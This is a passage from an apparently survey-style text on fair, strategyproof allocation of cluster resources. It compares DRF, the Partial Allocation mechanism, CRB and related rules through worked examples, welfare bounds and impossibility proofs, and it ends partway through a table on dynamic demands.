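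### Discarding goods to keep agents honest

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel proposed a strategyproof alternative in 2013, the *Partial Allocation mechanism*. It finds the Nash outcome from the reports, then gives each agent only a fraction of its bundle and discards the rest. The fraction for agent i is

fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities in the Nash outcome) / (product of the others' utilities in the Nash outcome without agent i)

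Agent i keeps less the more its presence hurts the others. The discarded goods play the same role as the payments in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

A Leontief agent that keeps a fraction f of its bundle keeps a fraction f of its utility. Agent i's final utility is therefore the product of all agents' utilities in the Nash outcome, divided by a number that agent i's report cannot affect. If agent i reports honestly, the Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest possible product, so a lie cannot help.

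In the cluster, either agent alone would have a utility of 1. Agent 1 therefore keeps 6/11 of its bundle, and agent 2 keeps 10/11 of its own. Their final utilities are

- agent 1: 10/11 × 6/11 = 60/121
- agent 2: 6/11 × 10/11 = 60/121

Both agents end up with a utility of about 0.496. If agent 2 again reports (1, 2/3), its bundle in the Nash outcome is worth 3/4, but it keeps only half of that bundle because agent 1's utility has fallen to 1/2. Agent 2's final utility is 0.375, so it no longer gains by lying.

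To keep agents truthful, the mechanism in this example discards about 26 per cent of the CPUs and 42 per cent of the memory. Each agent does slightly worse than with an equal split and much worse than under DRF, which gives each of them 2/3. The mechanism cannot return the discarded goods, because agents who expected to get them back would again have a reason to lie.

In return, the mechanism guarantees every agent at least 1/e of its utility in the Nash outcome, where e is now the constant 2.718, so about 37 per cent. Suppose agent i leaves and the Nash rule divides everything among the others. At the old prices, an agent whose utility grows by a factor k now holds goods that cost at least k units of money. The whole supply still costs n units, so the factors of the remaining n − 1 agents add up to at most n. Their product is therefore at most

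(n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹

which is always below e. The fraction fᵢ is one divided by the product of these factors, so it is always above 1/e. With two agents it is at least 1/2, and with three at least 4/9.

DRF gives no such guarantee relative to the Nash outcome. Suppose one agent needs CPUs and a trace of memory, while ten agents need memory and a trace of CPUs. Under DRF, memory runs out when every agent has about a tenth of its main good, so the first agent gets only a tenth of the CPUs and the rest stay idle. In the Nash outcome, the first agent gets nearly all the CPUs. It also gets nearly all of them under the Partial Allocation mechanism, because its presence barely reduces the others' shares. The ten memory users compete with one another, so under this mechanism each keeps only about 39 per cent of its tenth of the memory.

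Lou and Luo describe the mechanism as an e-approximation of the largest Nash product, measured by the geometric mean. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta consider it unsuitable for many real settings because it leaves goods unallocated. They leave open whether a strategyproof rule can come close to the largest Nash product without wasting goods.

The Nash product rule can be manipulated here because agents compete for private bundles, but it is strategyproof when agents share one budget, as a later section explains.

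## How much total benefit is lost to keep people honest?

Under Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), agents never gain by lying, but their utilities can add up to much less than the goods allow. Part of this loss comes from requiring fairness and part from requiring honesty. With two goods and many agents, requiring honesty adds almost nothing to the loss. With three or more goods, no strategyproof rule that guarantees everybody the value of an equal share has a better worst case than splitting everything equally.

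### A few specialists in a crowd

With m goods, social welfare (the sum of the agents' utilities) can't exceed m, because the agents who need a particular good more than any other good can't together use more than its whole supply.

Parkes and colleagues give an example in which DRF reaches only about 1/m of the best possible welfare. There are m goods, m specialists who each need a different good and nothing else, and n − m generalists who need all goods equally. Welfare is highest, at m, when each specialist gets the whole supply of its good. Under DRF the total demand for every good is n − m + 1, so each agent gets utility 1/(n − m + 1). With 3 goods and 100 agents, the utilities add up to 100/98, or about 1.02, instead of 3.

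DRF can't do worse than this, because the sharing incentive keeps welfare at 1 or above.

Every other rule that satisfies the sharing incentive has the same problem. The 97 generalists in the example must together get at least 97 per cent of every good, which leaves each specialist at most 3 per cent of the good it wants. Welfare is therefore at most 0.97 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.06.

Envy-freeness leads to the same bound if each specialist also needs a little of every other good, say 1 per cent as much as it needs of its main good. A specialist with utility x then holds at least 0.01x of every good, so a generalist envies it unless the generalist's own utility is at least 0.01x. With 10,000 generalists, their utilities add up to at least 100x. They can't add up to more than 1, so x is at most 0.01.

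### Why no strategyproof rule can do better

Parkes and colleagues prove the same bound for strategyproofness, even though it seems less restrictive because it doesn't require anybody to get a minimum amount. For any factor below m, no strategyproof rule can guarantee welfare within that factor of the maximum once there are enough agents. The theorem also covers rules that are unfair or inefficient.

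The proof relies on the fact that few agents can hold a large share of every good. If 10,000 agents share CPUs and memory, for example, fewer than 100 of them can each have more than 1 per cent of both. A generalist must not be able to join these few by posing as a specialist.

1. All agents start as generalists. Divide them into two halves of 5,000. An agent in half A can turn into a CPU specialist with demand vector (1, 0.1), and an agent in half B can turn into a memory specialist with (0.1, 1).
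2. Suppose agent b in half B has specialised, and consider agent a in half A. If a is not a large holder as a generalist, its utility is at most 0.01. If specialising would make it a large holder, then a could pose as a specialist while still a generalist, and its utility would exceed 0.01. A strategyproof rule can't allow this.
3. So for any given b, only agents who were already large holders can be large holders after specialising. There are fewer than 100 of them in half A. The same holds for half B, given any a.
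4. There are 25 million pairs of one agent from each half. In at most 500,000 of them, a is a large holder after both have specialised, and in at most 500,000, b is. In at least 24 million pairs, neither is a large holder.
5. In such a pair, each specialist has at most 1 per cent of some good. It needs at least 0.1 of every good for a utility of 1, so its utility is at most 0.1. The generalists' utilities add up to at most 1, so total welfare is at most 1.2.

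If the rule divided everything between the two specialists, each would get a utility of 1/1.1, and welfare would be 1.82. The strategyproof rule therefore falls short by a factor of at least 1.5. With 100 million agents and specialists who need only 1 per cent as much of the other good, the factor is 1.94. With m goods, the proof divides the agents into m groups and picks one specialist from each.

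Parkes and colleagues see the theorem as justifying DRF, because other rules with any one of these properties have the same worst case. But the bound is weak support for DRF, since an equal split, whose welfare is always exactly 1, also meets it.

### Comparing rules with the best fair allocation

Bei, Li and Luo (2022) point out in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* that the old benchmark can't distinguish between rules with the sharing incentive, because they all have a worst-case ratio of m. Since many systems have to be fair anyway, the paper introduces the fair-ratio, which compares each rule only with allocations that are envy-free and have the sharing incentive.

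The three agents from an earlier example, with demand vectors (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1), illustrate the difference. Each gets 5/11 under DRF, so welfare is 15/11, or about 1.36. In the best fair allocation, agent 1 gets only the guaranteed 1/3, because it needs more goods per unit of utility than the others. Agents 2 and 3 then use up both goods:

- good 1: 1/3 + u₂ + u₃/5 = 1
- good 2: 2/15 + u₂/5 + u₃ = 1

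The solution is u₂ = 37/72 and u₃ = 55/72, so welfare is 29/18, or about 1.61. Agent 1 doesn't envy agent 2, because agent 1 would get a utility of 0.26 from agent 2's bundle. Without the fairness conditions, agent 1 would get nothing, the others would each get a utility of 5/6, and welfare would be 1.67. The fairness conditions therefore reduce welfare by about 0.06 here, and DRF reduces it by another 0.25.

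DRF's loss can be much larger. Suppose 90 of 100 agents have the demand vector (1, 0.01), 9 have (0.99, 1) and the last has (0.005, 1). Under DRF, good 1 runs out when everybody has a utility of 0.0101, so welfare is 1.01 and 89 per cent of good 2 stays idle. A fair allocation can give the first 99 agents a utility of 0.01 each and the last agent the rest of good 2, about 90 per cent of the supply, which raises welfare to 1.89. Nobody envies the last agent, because its bundle contains less than half a per cent of good 1, too little to give any other agent a utility of 0.01.

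Bei and colleagues show that DRF's fair-ratio with two goods is 2 − α, where α is the fraction of agents in the smaller group when we divide agents by the good they need most. If that group is tiny, DRF can lose almost half the welfare that a fair allocation could reach.

### Helping the agents who need the least

Bei and colleagues designed several rules for two goods that start by giving every agent a utility of 1/n. These rules differ from DRF in how they divide what is left. Within each group, they give extra to the agents who hold the least of the good that its members need less. When these agents catch up with the next one, that agent joins them and their amounts rise together. The agents receiving extra, called active agents, therefore all hold the same amount of that good, and nobody in the group holds less, which prevents envy within the group.

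No agent ends up with more than 1/n of its other good. Otherwise, every agent would hold at least 1/n of that good and some would hold more, which would exceed the supply. An agent therefore gains nothing by pretending to belong to the other group.

The simplest of these rules, UNB, gives all the extra to the smaller group. Suppose an agent in that group lies about its proportions and gains. It must get more of both goods, so it is active, and the level of the active agents has risen. Every other agent in its group is then at least as well off as before, and the larger group still gets exactly 1/n each. The lie would help one agent and hurt nobody, which is impossible because the honest outcome was efficient. UNB's fair-ratio is 1 + α, which is at worst 3/2, when the groups are equally large.

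A second rule, BAL, gives both groups extra utility, in proportion to how much of each group's main good is left after every agent has utility 1/n. This lowers the fair-ratio to at most 4/3, but agents can gain by lying. If two agents have the demand vectors (1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1), agent 2's utility is 9/14, about 0.64. If agent 2 claims to need (1/2, 1), less of good 1 appears to be left over, so agent 1 gets less of the extra and agent 2's utility rises to 2/3.

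BAL* corrects this. When it calculates how much of each good is left, it ignores the share of the agent in each group who needs the least of the other good. In the example, it therefore treats half of each good as left, so both agents' shares rise at the same speed, and agent 2 gets 2/3 by being honest. BAL* is strategyproof, and its fair-ratio approaches BAL's as the number of agents grows.

UNB does better when one group is small, and BAL* does better when the groups are similar in size. A hybrid rule uses UNB when the smaller group has at most 2 − √3 of the agents, about 27 per cent, and BAL* otherwise. Its fair-ratio is at most 3 − √3, or about 1.268, when there are many agents.

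All these rules are efficient and envy-free, and they satisfy the sharing incentive. The hybrid, UNB and BAL* are also strategyproof, so DRF is not the only rule with all four properties.

### Choosing the speed more carefully

Lou and Luo generalise these rules in a framework called Adaptive-Speed Fairness. Each rule sets the relative speed of the two groups from the fraction of agents in the smaller group and the amounts of the two goods that are left, calculated as in BAL*. BAL* uses the ratio of the two amounts. Their best rule raises this ratio to a power between 1 and 2, which gives more of the extra to the group whose main good is more plentiful. The rule is strategyproof, and with many agents its fair-ratio is 2/(2√2 − 1), or about 1.094.

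The worst case is a cluster where 71 per cent of the agents need almost only good 1 and the other 29 per cent need almost only good 2. A fair allocation can use nearly all of both goods, for a welfare of about 2. Under Lou and Luo's rule, good 2 runs out when the larger group has only 83 per cent of good 1. The rest of good 1 goes unused because every agent needs at least a little of good 2, so welfare is about 1.83.

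No rule in this framework can have a fair-ratio below about 1.079, because the three numbers leave out too much information. Lou and Luo show this with two large clusters. In both, two thirds of the agents need good 1 and hardly any of good 2. The other agents all need (1/3, 1) in the uniform cluster, but in the mixed cluster one of them needs hardly any of good 1.

In the uniform cluster, the smaller group should get all the extra. The mixed cluster needs a different division, because its one unusual agent can take all the remaining good 2 and leave the remaining good 1 to the larger group. The framework ignores the smallest need in each group, so it assigns the same three numbers to both clusters and must use the same speed for both. At any speed, it loses a factor of about 1.079 or more in one of the clusters.

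### Correcting for one agent

A rule that comes closer to the best fair allocation must therefore use more of the information in the reports. Simply choosing the best fair allocation would not be strategyproof. Suppose agent 1 needs (1, a) and agent 2 needs (b, 1), and the best fair allocation uses up both goods. Agent 1's utility is then

(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

which rises with a. If agent 1 exaggerates its need for good 2, that good looks scarcer. To use up both goods, the rule has to take some utility from agent 2, the main user of good 2, and give it to agent 1. In Lou and Luo's example, a is 1/2 and b is 3/5, so agent 1 gets 4/7 by being honest. If it claims that a is 3/5, it gets 5/8.

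Their solution is Corrected Resource Balancing (CRB). It starts from the same 1/n for everybody and helps the same agents first within each group. Let p be the amount of good 2 that each active agent in group 1 holds, and q the amount of good 1 that each active agent in group 2 holds. Using up both goods would mean using equal fractions of their supplies. CRB instead requires

(use of good 2) − p = (use of good 1) − q

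and raises p and q together until a good runs out. If no feasible levels meet this condition, it raises only one group. Because all active agents in a group hold the same amount of their other good, subtracting p or q removes exactly one agent's holding, whoever that agent is. An exaggerated claim therefore no longer shifts the balance in the liar's favour.

Suppose an agent in group 1 lies and gains:

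1. It must get more of both goods. It is therefore active, and p has risen, so the rest of group 1 is at least as well off as before.
2. The honest outcome was efficient, because CRB always uses up a good. Somebody must therefore lose, so q has fallen.
3. Now subtract the right side of the condition from the left. The honest agents in group 1 add at least as much to the use of good 1 as to the use of good 2. Those in group 2 give up at least as much of good 2 as of good 1. Neither change can raise the difference, and the fall in q lowers it.
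4. The liar uses more of good 1, which also lowers the difference. Its holding of good 2 now cancels out against p, so it can't raise the difference.
5. The difference has therefore fallen, but the rule keeps it at zero whatever the reports. This is a contradiction, so the lie can't have helped.

A similar argument covers the cases where CRB raises only one group.

When each group has one agent, the condition makes the agents' utilities equal, so CRB is the same as DRF. In the example, both agents get 5/8, and if agent 1 lies, it gains only some of good 2 that it can't use. Welfare is 1.25, below the best fair value of 1.286.

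With more agents, the correction matters less, because it concerns only one agent in each group. Suppose good 1 runs out under CRB, but some fair allocation has higher welfare. That allocation must shift utility from group 1 to group 2. Group 1 frees at most one unit of good 2 for each unit of utility it loses, while group 2 needs a full unit of good 2 for each unit of utility it gains, so the net gain can't exceed the amount of good 2 that CRB left idle. When good 1 runs out, by the condition, this amount is q − p, which is at most 1/n. Welfare is always at least 1, so CRB's fair-ratio is at most 1 + 1/n.

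The table compares the rules for the three agents with demand vectors (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5) and (1/5, 1). Its last column gives the worst-case fair-ratio for very large numbers of agents.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Welfare | Fair-ratio, many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 2 |
| UNB | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 1.5 |
| BAL* | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.333 |
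| Best adaptive-speed rule | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.55 | 1.094 |
| CRB | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Best fair allocation | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.61 | – |

CRB leaves 4 per cent of good 2 idle here, and its welfare is 0.033 below the best fair welfare. It leaves goods idle only when nobody can use them without more of the good that has run out, whereas the Partial Allocation mechanism discards useful goods to keep agents honest.

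### The loss that remains with two goods

Some loss is unavoidable for any rule that is strategyproof, efficient and envy-free and has the sharing incentive. Lou and Luo first show this for two agents who report (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1). If both had utilities below 2/3, neither good would run out, so an efficient rule must give one of them, say agent 2, at least 2/3.

Now suppose agent 2 actually needs almost none of good 1. It could still report (1/2, 1) and get at least 2/3, so a strategyproof rule must give it at least 2/3 when it reports honestly. That leaves at most 1/3 of good 2 for agent 1, so agent 1's utility is at most 2/3 and welfare is at most 4/3. A fair allocation could give agent 2 only 1/2 and agent 1 almost all of good 1, for a welfare of nearly 3/2. The rule therefore loses a factor of at least 9/8.

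Adding agents who need both goods equally extends the argument to any n and gives a lower bound of 1 + 1/(9n + 6). With 100 agents, the best possible fair-ratio is therefore between 1.001 and 1.01. Both bounds approach 1 at the same rate, but the upper bound is about nine times as far from 1 as the lower bound, so a better rule than CRB may exist.

Lou and Luo also tested the rules on random clusters. For each setting, they divided the best fair welfare by each rule's welfare and averaged this ratio over 1,000 clusters. In the first test, each cluster had 100 agents, with 5 to 50 per cent of them in the smaller group. CRB's average ratio was below 1.003 in every setting. Among the other rules, UNB did best when the smaller group had at most 15 per cent of the agents, the adaptive-speed rule between 20 and 35 per cent, and BAL* at 40 per cent or more.

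The second test used the CPU and memory needs of tasks submitted to a Google cluster. About two thirds of them needed mainly CPU. CRB's average fell from 1.011 with 10 agents to 1.002 with 100, compared with worst-case guarantees of 1.1 and 1.01. CRB had the lowest average in every setting of both tests. These averages measure how much welfare the rules lose in typical clusters when everybody is honest, not whether real users would report honestly.

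### Three or more goods

CRB's success does not extend to three or more goods. Bei and colleagues proved that with m goods, where m is at least four, every rule with the same four properties has a fair-ratio of m, the same as DRF's. For three goods, they showed only that the ratio is between 2 and 3. Lou and Luo closed this gap with fewer assumptions, proving that for any m of at least three, every rule that is strategyproof and has the sharing incentive has a fair-ratio of m.

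The proof is another counting argument. With three goods, it starts with a large crowd of agents who need good 1 and almost nothing else, plus two small groups of √n agents each. One small group needs mainly good 2 and the other mainly good 3, but both also need half as much of good 1 as of their main good. The sharing incentive reserves nearly all of good 1 for the crowd, so the small groups can have only about 2/√n of it between them.

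Now suppose one agent in each small group changes so that it needs far less of every good except its main one. A fair allocation can then give these two agents nearly all of goods 2 and 3 while the crowd uses good 1, bringing welfare close to 3.

A strategyproof rule can't do this for every choice of the two agents. If an agent would get a large utility after the change, it could have got part of that utility before the change by lying, so the rule must already give it enough of good 1 that lying wouldn't help. Good 1 is too scarce to give that much to many agents. For some choice of two agents, the rule must therefore give both very little, and welfare stays close to 1.

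The details depend on how much each agent's needs shrink. If agent number i in a small group changes, its needs for the other goods shrink by a factor of i√n. To give this agent a utility of U after the change, the rule must already give it about U/(2i√n) of good 1 before the change. For a whole group, these amounts add up to

U/(2√n) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/√n)

and they can't exceed the 2/√n that is available. The sum in brackets grows without limit as n grows, so U must shrink towards zero. To find a choice that works for both groups at once, the proof picks the agents at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/i.

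The proof must also show that the allocation with welfare near 3 is fair. It prevents envy by raising the allocations of the lower-numbered agents in the changed agent's group, and the shrinking factors keep the resulting loss small for every i. The higher-numbered agents feel no envy because they need much more of the third good than the changed agent holds. This last argument does not work with only two goods.

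Lou and Luo report that Fithian, Niazadeh and Nuti independently proved the result for three goods, using essentially the same weights of 1/i. Both teams used AI to develop their proofs. Chicago Booth's *Unlocking the Math Behind Better Decisions* describes Niazadeh and Nuti's work, which Fithian supported, as an experiment in what off-the-shelf AI tools can do in theoretical operations research.

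Choosing the allocation by lottery does not improve the fair-ratio either. Lou and Luo consider rules that give everybody at least the value of an equal share, whatever the lottery's result, and under which each agent maximizes its expected utility by being honest. This honesty requirement is weaker than strategyproofness, but the same proof works with expected amounts, and the fair-ratio is still exactly m.

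These theorems concern the worst case over any number of agents. Lou and Luo's bound approaches 3 very slowly because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows logarithmically. For three goods, their proof rules out a fair-ratio of 2 only when there are more than about 10²⁷ agents, whereas DRF can lose nearly half the fair welfare with 100 agents and two goods. The proof therefore doesn't exclude rules that do better than DRF in clusters of ordinary size. Bei and colleagues have extended UNB to more than two goods, keeping all four properties, with a fair-ratio that is never worse than DRF's.

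## Does the protection survive whole tasks, many machines and changing needs?

The proofs for Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) assume that agents can run fractions of a task, that all goods are in one pool, and that agents report once and can always use more. Real clusters violate all three assumptions. In most of these cases some rule is still strategyproof, but it gives up efficiency or another guarantee.

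### Half a task is worth nothing

So far, an agent with enough goods for 1.8 tasks has had a utility of 1.8. Many real tasks produce nothing until they are complete, so Parkes and colleagues also study a model that counts only whole tasks. If an agent needs bᵣ of each good r per task and receives xᵣ, its utility is the largest whole number t for which xᵣ ≥ t·bᵣ for every good. The goods remain divisible, but utility becomes a step function that rises by 1 each time the bundle has enough for another task. Agents now report the size of a task as well as its proportions, and they can lie about either.

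DRF can divide the goods as before, ignoring task sizes, and let each agent run as many whole tasks as fit in its bundle. This version is still strategyproof because a lie cannot raise the number of tasks before rounding down, and so cannot raise it afterward. It also keeps envy-freeness and the sharing incentive for the same reason, but it loses efficiency. In an example from Parkes and colleagues, two agents need 1/10 and 2/5 of a single good per task. DRF gives each of them half, so they run five tasks and one task. Moving a tenth of the good from the second agent to the first would let them run six and one.

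A scheduler wastes less if it hands out whole tasks one at a time, always to the agent with the smallest dominant share. But Metin showed that agents can manipulate such schedulers. Suppose two agents each need a third of a good per task, and agent 1 wins ties. If both are honest, agent 1 gets a task, then agent 2, then agent 1 again. If agent 2 claims to need two thirds per task, agent 1 gets its first third, and agent 2 then gets the other two thirds, which lets it run two tasks instead of one.

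### Two impossibility proofs

No better scheduler can remove this problem entirely. Parkes and colleagues prove that with whole tasks, no rule is efficient and strategyproof and also has the sharing incentive. The proof needs only two agents and one good:

1. Each agent needs slightly more than half of the good per task, say 0.51. Only one task fits, and an efficient rule must run it. Suppose it goes to agent 1.
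2. Agent 2 now claims to need exactly 0.5. An equal share would be enough for one such task, so the sharing incentive entitles agent 2 to half of the good.
3. The other half is too small for agent 1 but seems to be enough for a second task of agent 2. An efficient rule must therefore give agent 2 everything.
4. Agent 2 can now run its real task, so the lie has paid off.

Envy-freeness conflicts with efficiency even if everybody is honest. If each of two agents needs the whole supply for one task, an efficient rule gives everything to one of them, and the other envies it. Parkes and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one bundle*. Agent i may envy agent j, but the envy must disappear once we remove from agent j's bundle the goods agent i needs for one task.

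An efficient rule can meet this standard, but not if it must also be strategyproof. Suppose two agents each need a third of the good per task. An efficient rule runs three tasks, and the standard rules out giving all three to one agent, so one agent, say agent 1, gets two and agent 2 gets one. If agent 2 now claims to need only a sixth per task, the rule can no longer leave it with a third of the good. That would be enough for two of its claimed tasks, while agent 1's two thirds, minus one sixth, would be enough for three. The only efficient division that meets the standard gives agent 2 two thirds of the good, enough for two of its real tasks instead of one. The standard tolerates envy worth one task, so an agent can reduce the envy it has to accept by claiming smaller tasks.

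Both proofs extend to several goods if every agent needs all of them equally. If efficiency is not required, the conflict disappears, because an equal split is strategyproof and envy-free and satisfies the sharing incentive property.

### SequentialMinMax

Parkes and colleagues conclude that strategyproofness seems to rule out reasonable mechanisms for whole tasks, and they design a rule that is not strategyproof. *SequentialMinMax* hands out one task at a time. For each agent whose next task still fits, it computes the largest dominant share anyone would hold after that agent got the task. It then gives a task to the agent for whom this number is smallest, and stops when no further task fits.

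SequentialMinMax compares the shares agents would have after their next task, not their current shares, which matters when tasks differ in size. Suppose agent 1 needs 0.6 of a good per task and agent 2 needs 0.5. Both start with nothing, so a scheduler that serves the agent with the smallest current share may start with agent 1. That leaves 0.4, so agent 2 can't run a task, although an equal share of 0.5 would have been enough for one. SequentialMinMax serves agent 2 first because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

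The same reasoning proves the sharing incentive in general. As long as some agent has fewer tasks than an equal share would allow, the rule can serve that agent without pushing anyone's dominant share above 1/n, so it never pushes a share above 1/n until everyone has as many tasks as an equal share would allow. The rule is efficient because it stops only when nothing more fits. It is also envy-free up to one bundle. Roughly, if agent j came to envy agent i by more than one task, the goods for one of j's tasks must have been free when the rule chose to serve i. Serving j would have led to a smaller maximum dominant share, so the rule would have served j instead.

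The rule is quick to compute and can keep running as agents arrive, leave or change their needs. But agents can gain under it by telling either of the lies in the impossibility proofs. In the second example, agent 2 claims that each of its tasks needs a sixth of the good. The rule brings both agents to a third of the good, then gives agent 2 the remaining third in two steps, because each step raises the maximum share less than another task for agent 1 would.

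### When the goods come in units too

GPUs, processor cores and memory blocks often come in whole units as well. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (Inamdar, Jain and Pandey, 2026) studies this case and requires the rule to hand out every unit. If every agent needs at least two goods, an envy-free allocation always exists, but it may be useless to everyone. For example, if two agents both need GPUs and memory, the rule can give all the GPUs to one and all the memory to the other. Neither can run anything with either bundle, so neither envies the other.

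A more useful goal is therefore to find the envy-free allocation with the highest welfare. Inamdar and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even with only one unit of each good, so a fast algorithm that solves every case is unlikely. They also extend the allocation that SequentialMinMax produces into one that hands out every unit and is still efficient and envy-free up to one bundle. For these results, they assume the agents' demands are known and do not address whether agents would report them honestly.

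### Goods spread over many machines

A task usually has to run on one machine, so a cluster's totals can overstate how many tasks it can run. The cluster in earlier examples has 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory, and DRF gives the memory-heavy agent enough for three tasks of 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes. Suppose the cluster is split into two servers, one with 1 CPU and 14 gigabytes and the other with 8 CPUs and 4 gigabytes. Even with both servers to itself, the agent can run only one task on each.

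Applying DRF to each server separately is feasible but can be very inefficient. Wang, Liang and Li, in *Multi-Resource Fair Allocation in Heterogeneous Cloud Computing Systems*, give an example with one server of 2 CPUs and 12 gigabytes of memory and another of 12 CPUs and 2 gigabytes. One user needs 0.2 CPUs and 1 gigabyte per task, and the other needs 1 CPU and 0.2 gigabytes. Under separate DRF allocations, each user runs six tasks. If each user instead gets all of the server that suits it, each runs ten.

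The DRFH rule measures each user's dominant share against the whole pool and makes the smallest share as large as possible within each server's capacity. If tasks are divisible and every user needs some of every good, DRFH is efficient, envy-free and group-strategyproof in the weaker sense.

The sharing incentive survives only in a weak form. Users do at least as well as under *some* equal division of the pool, but unequal servers can be divided equally in many ways. In the cluster above, the memory-heavy agent can run at most two tasks, which use a small share of the total memory. DRFH limits the CPU-heavy agent to the same dominant share, 0.38, so it runs 1.14 tasks, whereas with half of each server it could have run 1.5.

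### Whole tasks on many machines

*Strategyproof allocation of discrete jobs on multiple machines* (Friedman, Ghodsi and Psomas, 2014) combines whole tasks with separate machines. Psomas's master's thesis, *Strategyproof Allocation of Multidimensional Tasks on Clusters* (2014), sets out the results in detail. In this model the system hands out *containers*, each an isolated bundle of goods on one machine. A large container can hold several tasks, but an agent cannot merge two small containers. Cloud providers often hide whether two containers share a machine so that they can move containers freely.

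The lie in the first impossibility proof doesn't work with containers. An agent that needs 0.51 and claims 0.5 gets two containers of 0.5, and its task fits in neither. But a slightly longer example proves the impossibility even with containers. In that example, one machine has one unit each of two goods, and the agents need (0.25, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.25) per task.

1. Each agent could run four tasks alone, so the sharing incentive guarantees it two. One more task fits, for either agent. Suppose it goes to agent 1.
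2. Agent 2 now claims to need (1/6, 0.25). Two tasks each leave (1/6, 0.3) of the goods, which is enough for another of agent 2's claimed tasks but too little of good 1 for agent 1.
3. An efficient rule must give agent 2 a third container. Its real tasks fit in the larger containers, so it runs three instead of two.

Any two of efficiency, strategyproofness and the sharing incentive are still compatible. If agents choose in a fixed order and each takes all it can use, the rule is efficient and strategyproof. Splitting every machine equally among n agents is strategyproof but can leave shares too small to run any task, so the sharing incentive here instead requires that each agent get at least 1/n of the number of tasks it could run alone in the whole cluster, rounded down.

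Psomas shows that such an allocation always exists, using a version of the moving-knife method for cutting a cake. The machines stand in a row, and each agent moves along it, making a mark whenever the goods since its last mark are enough for its guaranteed number of tasks. The agent with the earliest first mark takes everything up to that mark. Among the others, the agent with the earliest second mark takes everything from there to its own second mark, and so on. Each agent's piece contains at least one full stretch that it marked off, so it can complete its guaranteed number of tasks.

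The impossibility applies only to deterministic rules. *Containerized DRF* (CDRF) chooses the allocation by lottery. On average, each agent runs the same fraction of the tasks it could run alone, and the rule makes this fraction as large as possible. With one machine and divisible tasks, CDRF is the same as DRF.

The two agents who each need a third of one good per task could each run three tasks alone. The lottery gives two tasks to one and one task to the other with equal probability, so each runs 1.5 on average. If agent 2 claims to need two thirds per task, it appears able to run only one task alone. Giving both agents the same fraction of what they could apparently run alone then yields, on average, 1.8 tasks for agent 1 and 0.6 containers for agent 2. Each container holds two of agent 2's real tasks, so agent 2 averages 1.2 tasks, fewer than the 1.5 it gets by telling the truth. The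 same lie succeeded against the scheduler that hands out tasks one at a time.

On average, CDRF is efficient and strategyproof and satisfies the sharing incentive. An agent that cares about its average number of tasks therefore gains nothing by lying. After the draw, though, it may get fewer tasks than its guaranteed number, or find that it would have got more by lying. Psomas shows that fixed allocations close to the average outcome are approximately strategyproof and approximately satisfy the sharing incentive.

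Efficiency on average is a stronger requirement than efficiency after the draw. In one of the thesis's examples, two machines have (100, 10) and (10, 100) of two goods, and two agents need (10, 1) and (1, 10) per task. If a coin toss decides who chooses first, the winner takes everything and runs 11 tasks. The loser can't gain without hurting the winner, so the outcome is efficient after the draw, but each agent averages only 5.5 tasks. CDRF gives each agent the machine that suits it, and both always run 10.

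### Jobs that come to an end

DRF also assumes that agents can always use more goods. Narayana and Kash (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands*, consider agents who each have a fixed amount of work and want to finish it as early as possible. The simplest adaptation, DRF-W, runs DRF among the unfinished agents and reruns it whenever one finishes. It is strategyproof and envy-free and has the sharing incentive. The strategyproofness result covers lies about proportions, with the amount of work held fixed.

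An agent in this setting never finishes sooner by understating its needs, though it may seem to have a new reason to do so, because the others finish sooner and leave it the whole cluster. Suppose agent 1 needs (1/2, 1) and agent 2 needs (1, 1/6), and either could do one unit of its work in an hour with the whole cluster. Agent 1 has two units of work and agent 2 has one. If both are honest, agent 2 finishes after 1.5 hours and agent 1 after 2.5. If agent 1 reports (0.45, 1), agent 2 finishes after 1.45 hours. But agent 1 gets only 90 per cent of the CPUs it needs, both before and after agent 2 finishes, so it takes about 2.67 hours.

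DRF-W is efficient only in the weak sense that no other schedule makes every agent finish earlier. If two agents each need the whole of one good for an hour, both finish after two hours under DRF-W. Running one job after the other would let the first agent finish after one hour without delaying the second.

As an efficient alternative, Narayana and Kash propose the Least Cost Product rule, which minimises the product of the finishing times. It corresponds to the Nash product rule, and like that rule it has the sharing incentive but is not strategyproof. They prove this with the demand vectors (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/6) again, this time with one unit of work each:

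| Rule and reports | Agent 1 finishes after | Agent 2 finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| DRF-W, both honest | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Least Cost Product, both honest | 1.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Least Cost Product, agent 1 reports (0.9, 1) | 1.02 hours | 1.9 hours |

Agent 1 gains about five minutes and agent 2 loses 24. With three or more agents, the rule can also cause envy, unlike the Nash product rule for divisible tasks.

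Narayana and Kash compared DRF-W with a simplified version of the efficient rule on 2,000 random examples for each group size from two to five agents, assuming honest reports. The efficient rule had the lower average finishing time in more than 95 per cent of cases and caused envy in at most 0.1 per cent. It made at least one agent better off than under DRF-W, and none worse off, in 40 per cent of cases with two agents and 18 per cent with five. The last agent usually finished sooner under DRF-W.

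### Asking for less today to get more tomorrow

Users' needs also change from day to day. A scheduler can apply DRF afresh in each round, which keeps every round strategyproof. But a user who is often active then collects far more over time than one who rarely needs the cluster. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) studies *Dynamic DRF*. In each round, users report their proportions and the most they can use, and the rule makes their cumulative allocations as equal as possible.

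Because the rule compensates users who have received little, a user may gain by asking for less. Fikioris and colleagues illustrate this with an example by Freeman and others, in which three users share 8 units of one good in each of three rounds:

| User | Wants in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Gets if all are honest | Gets if user 1 asks for nothing in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
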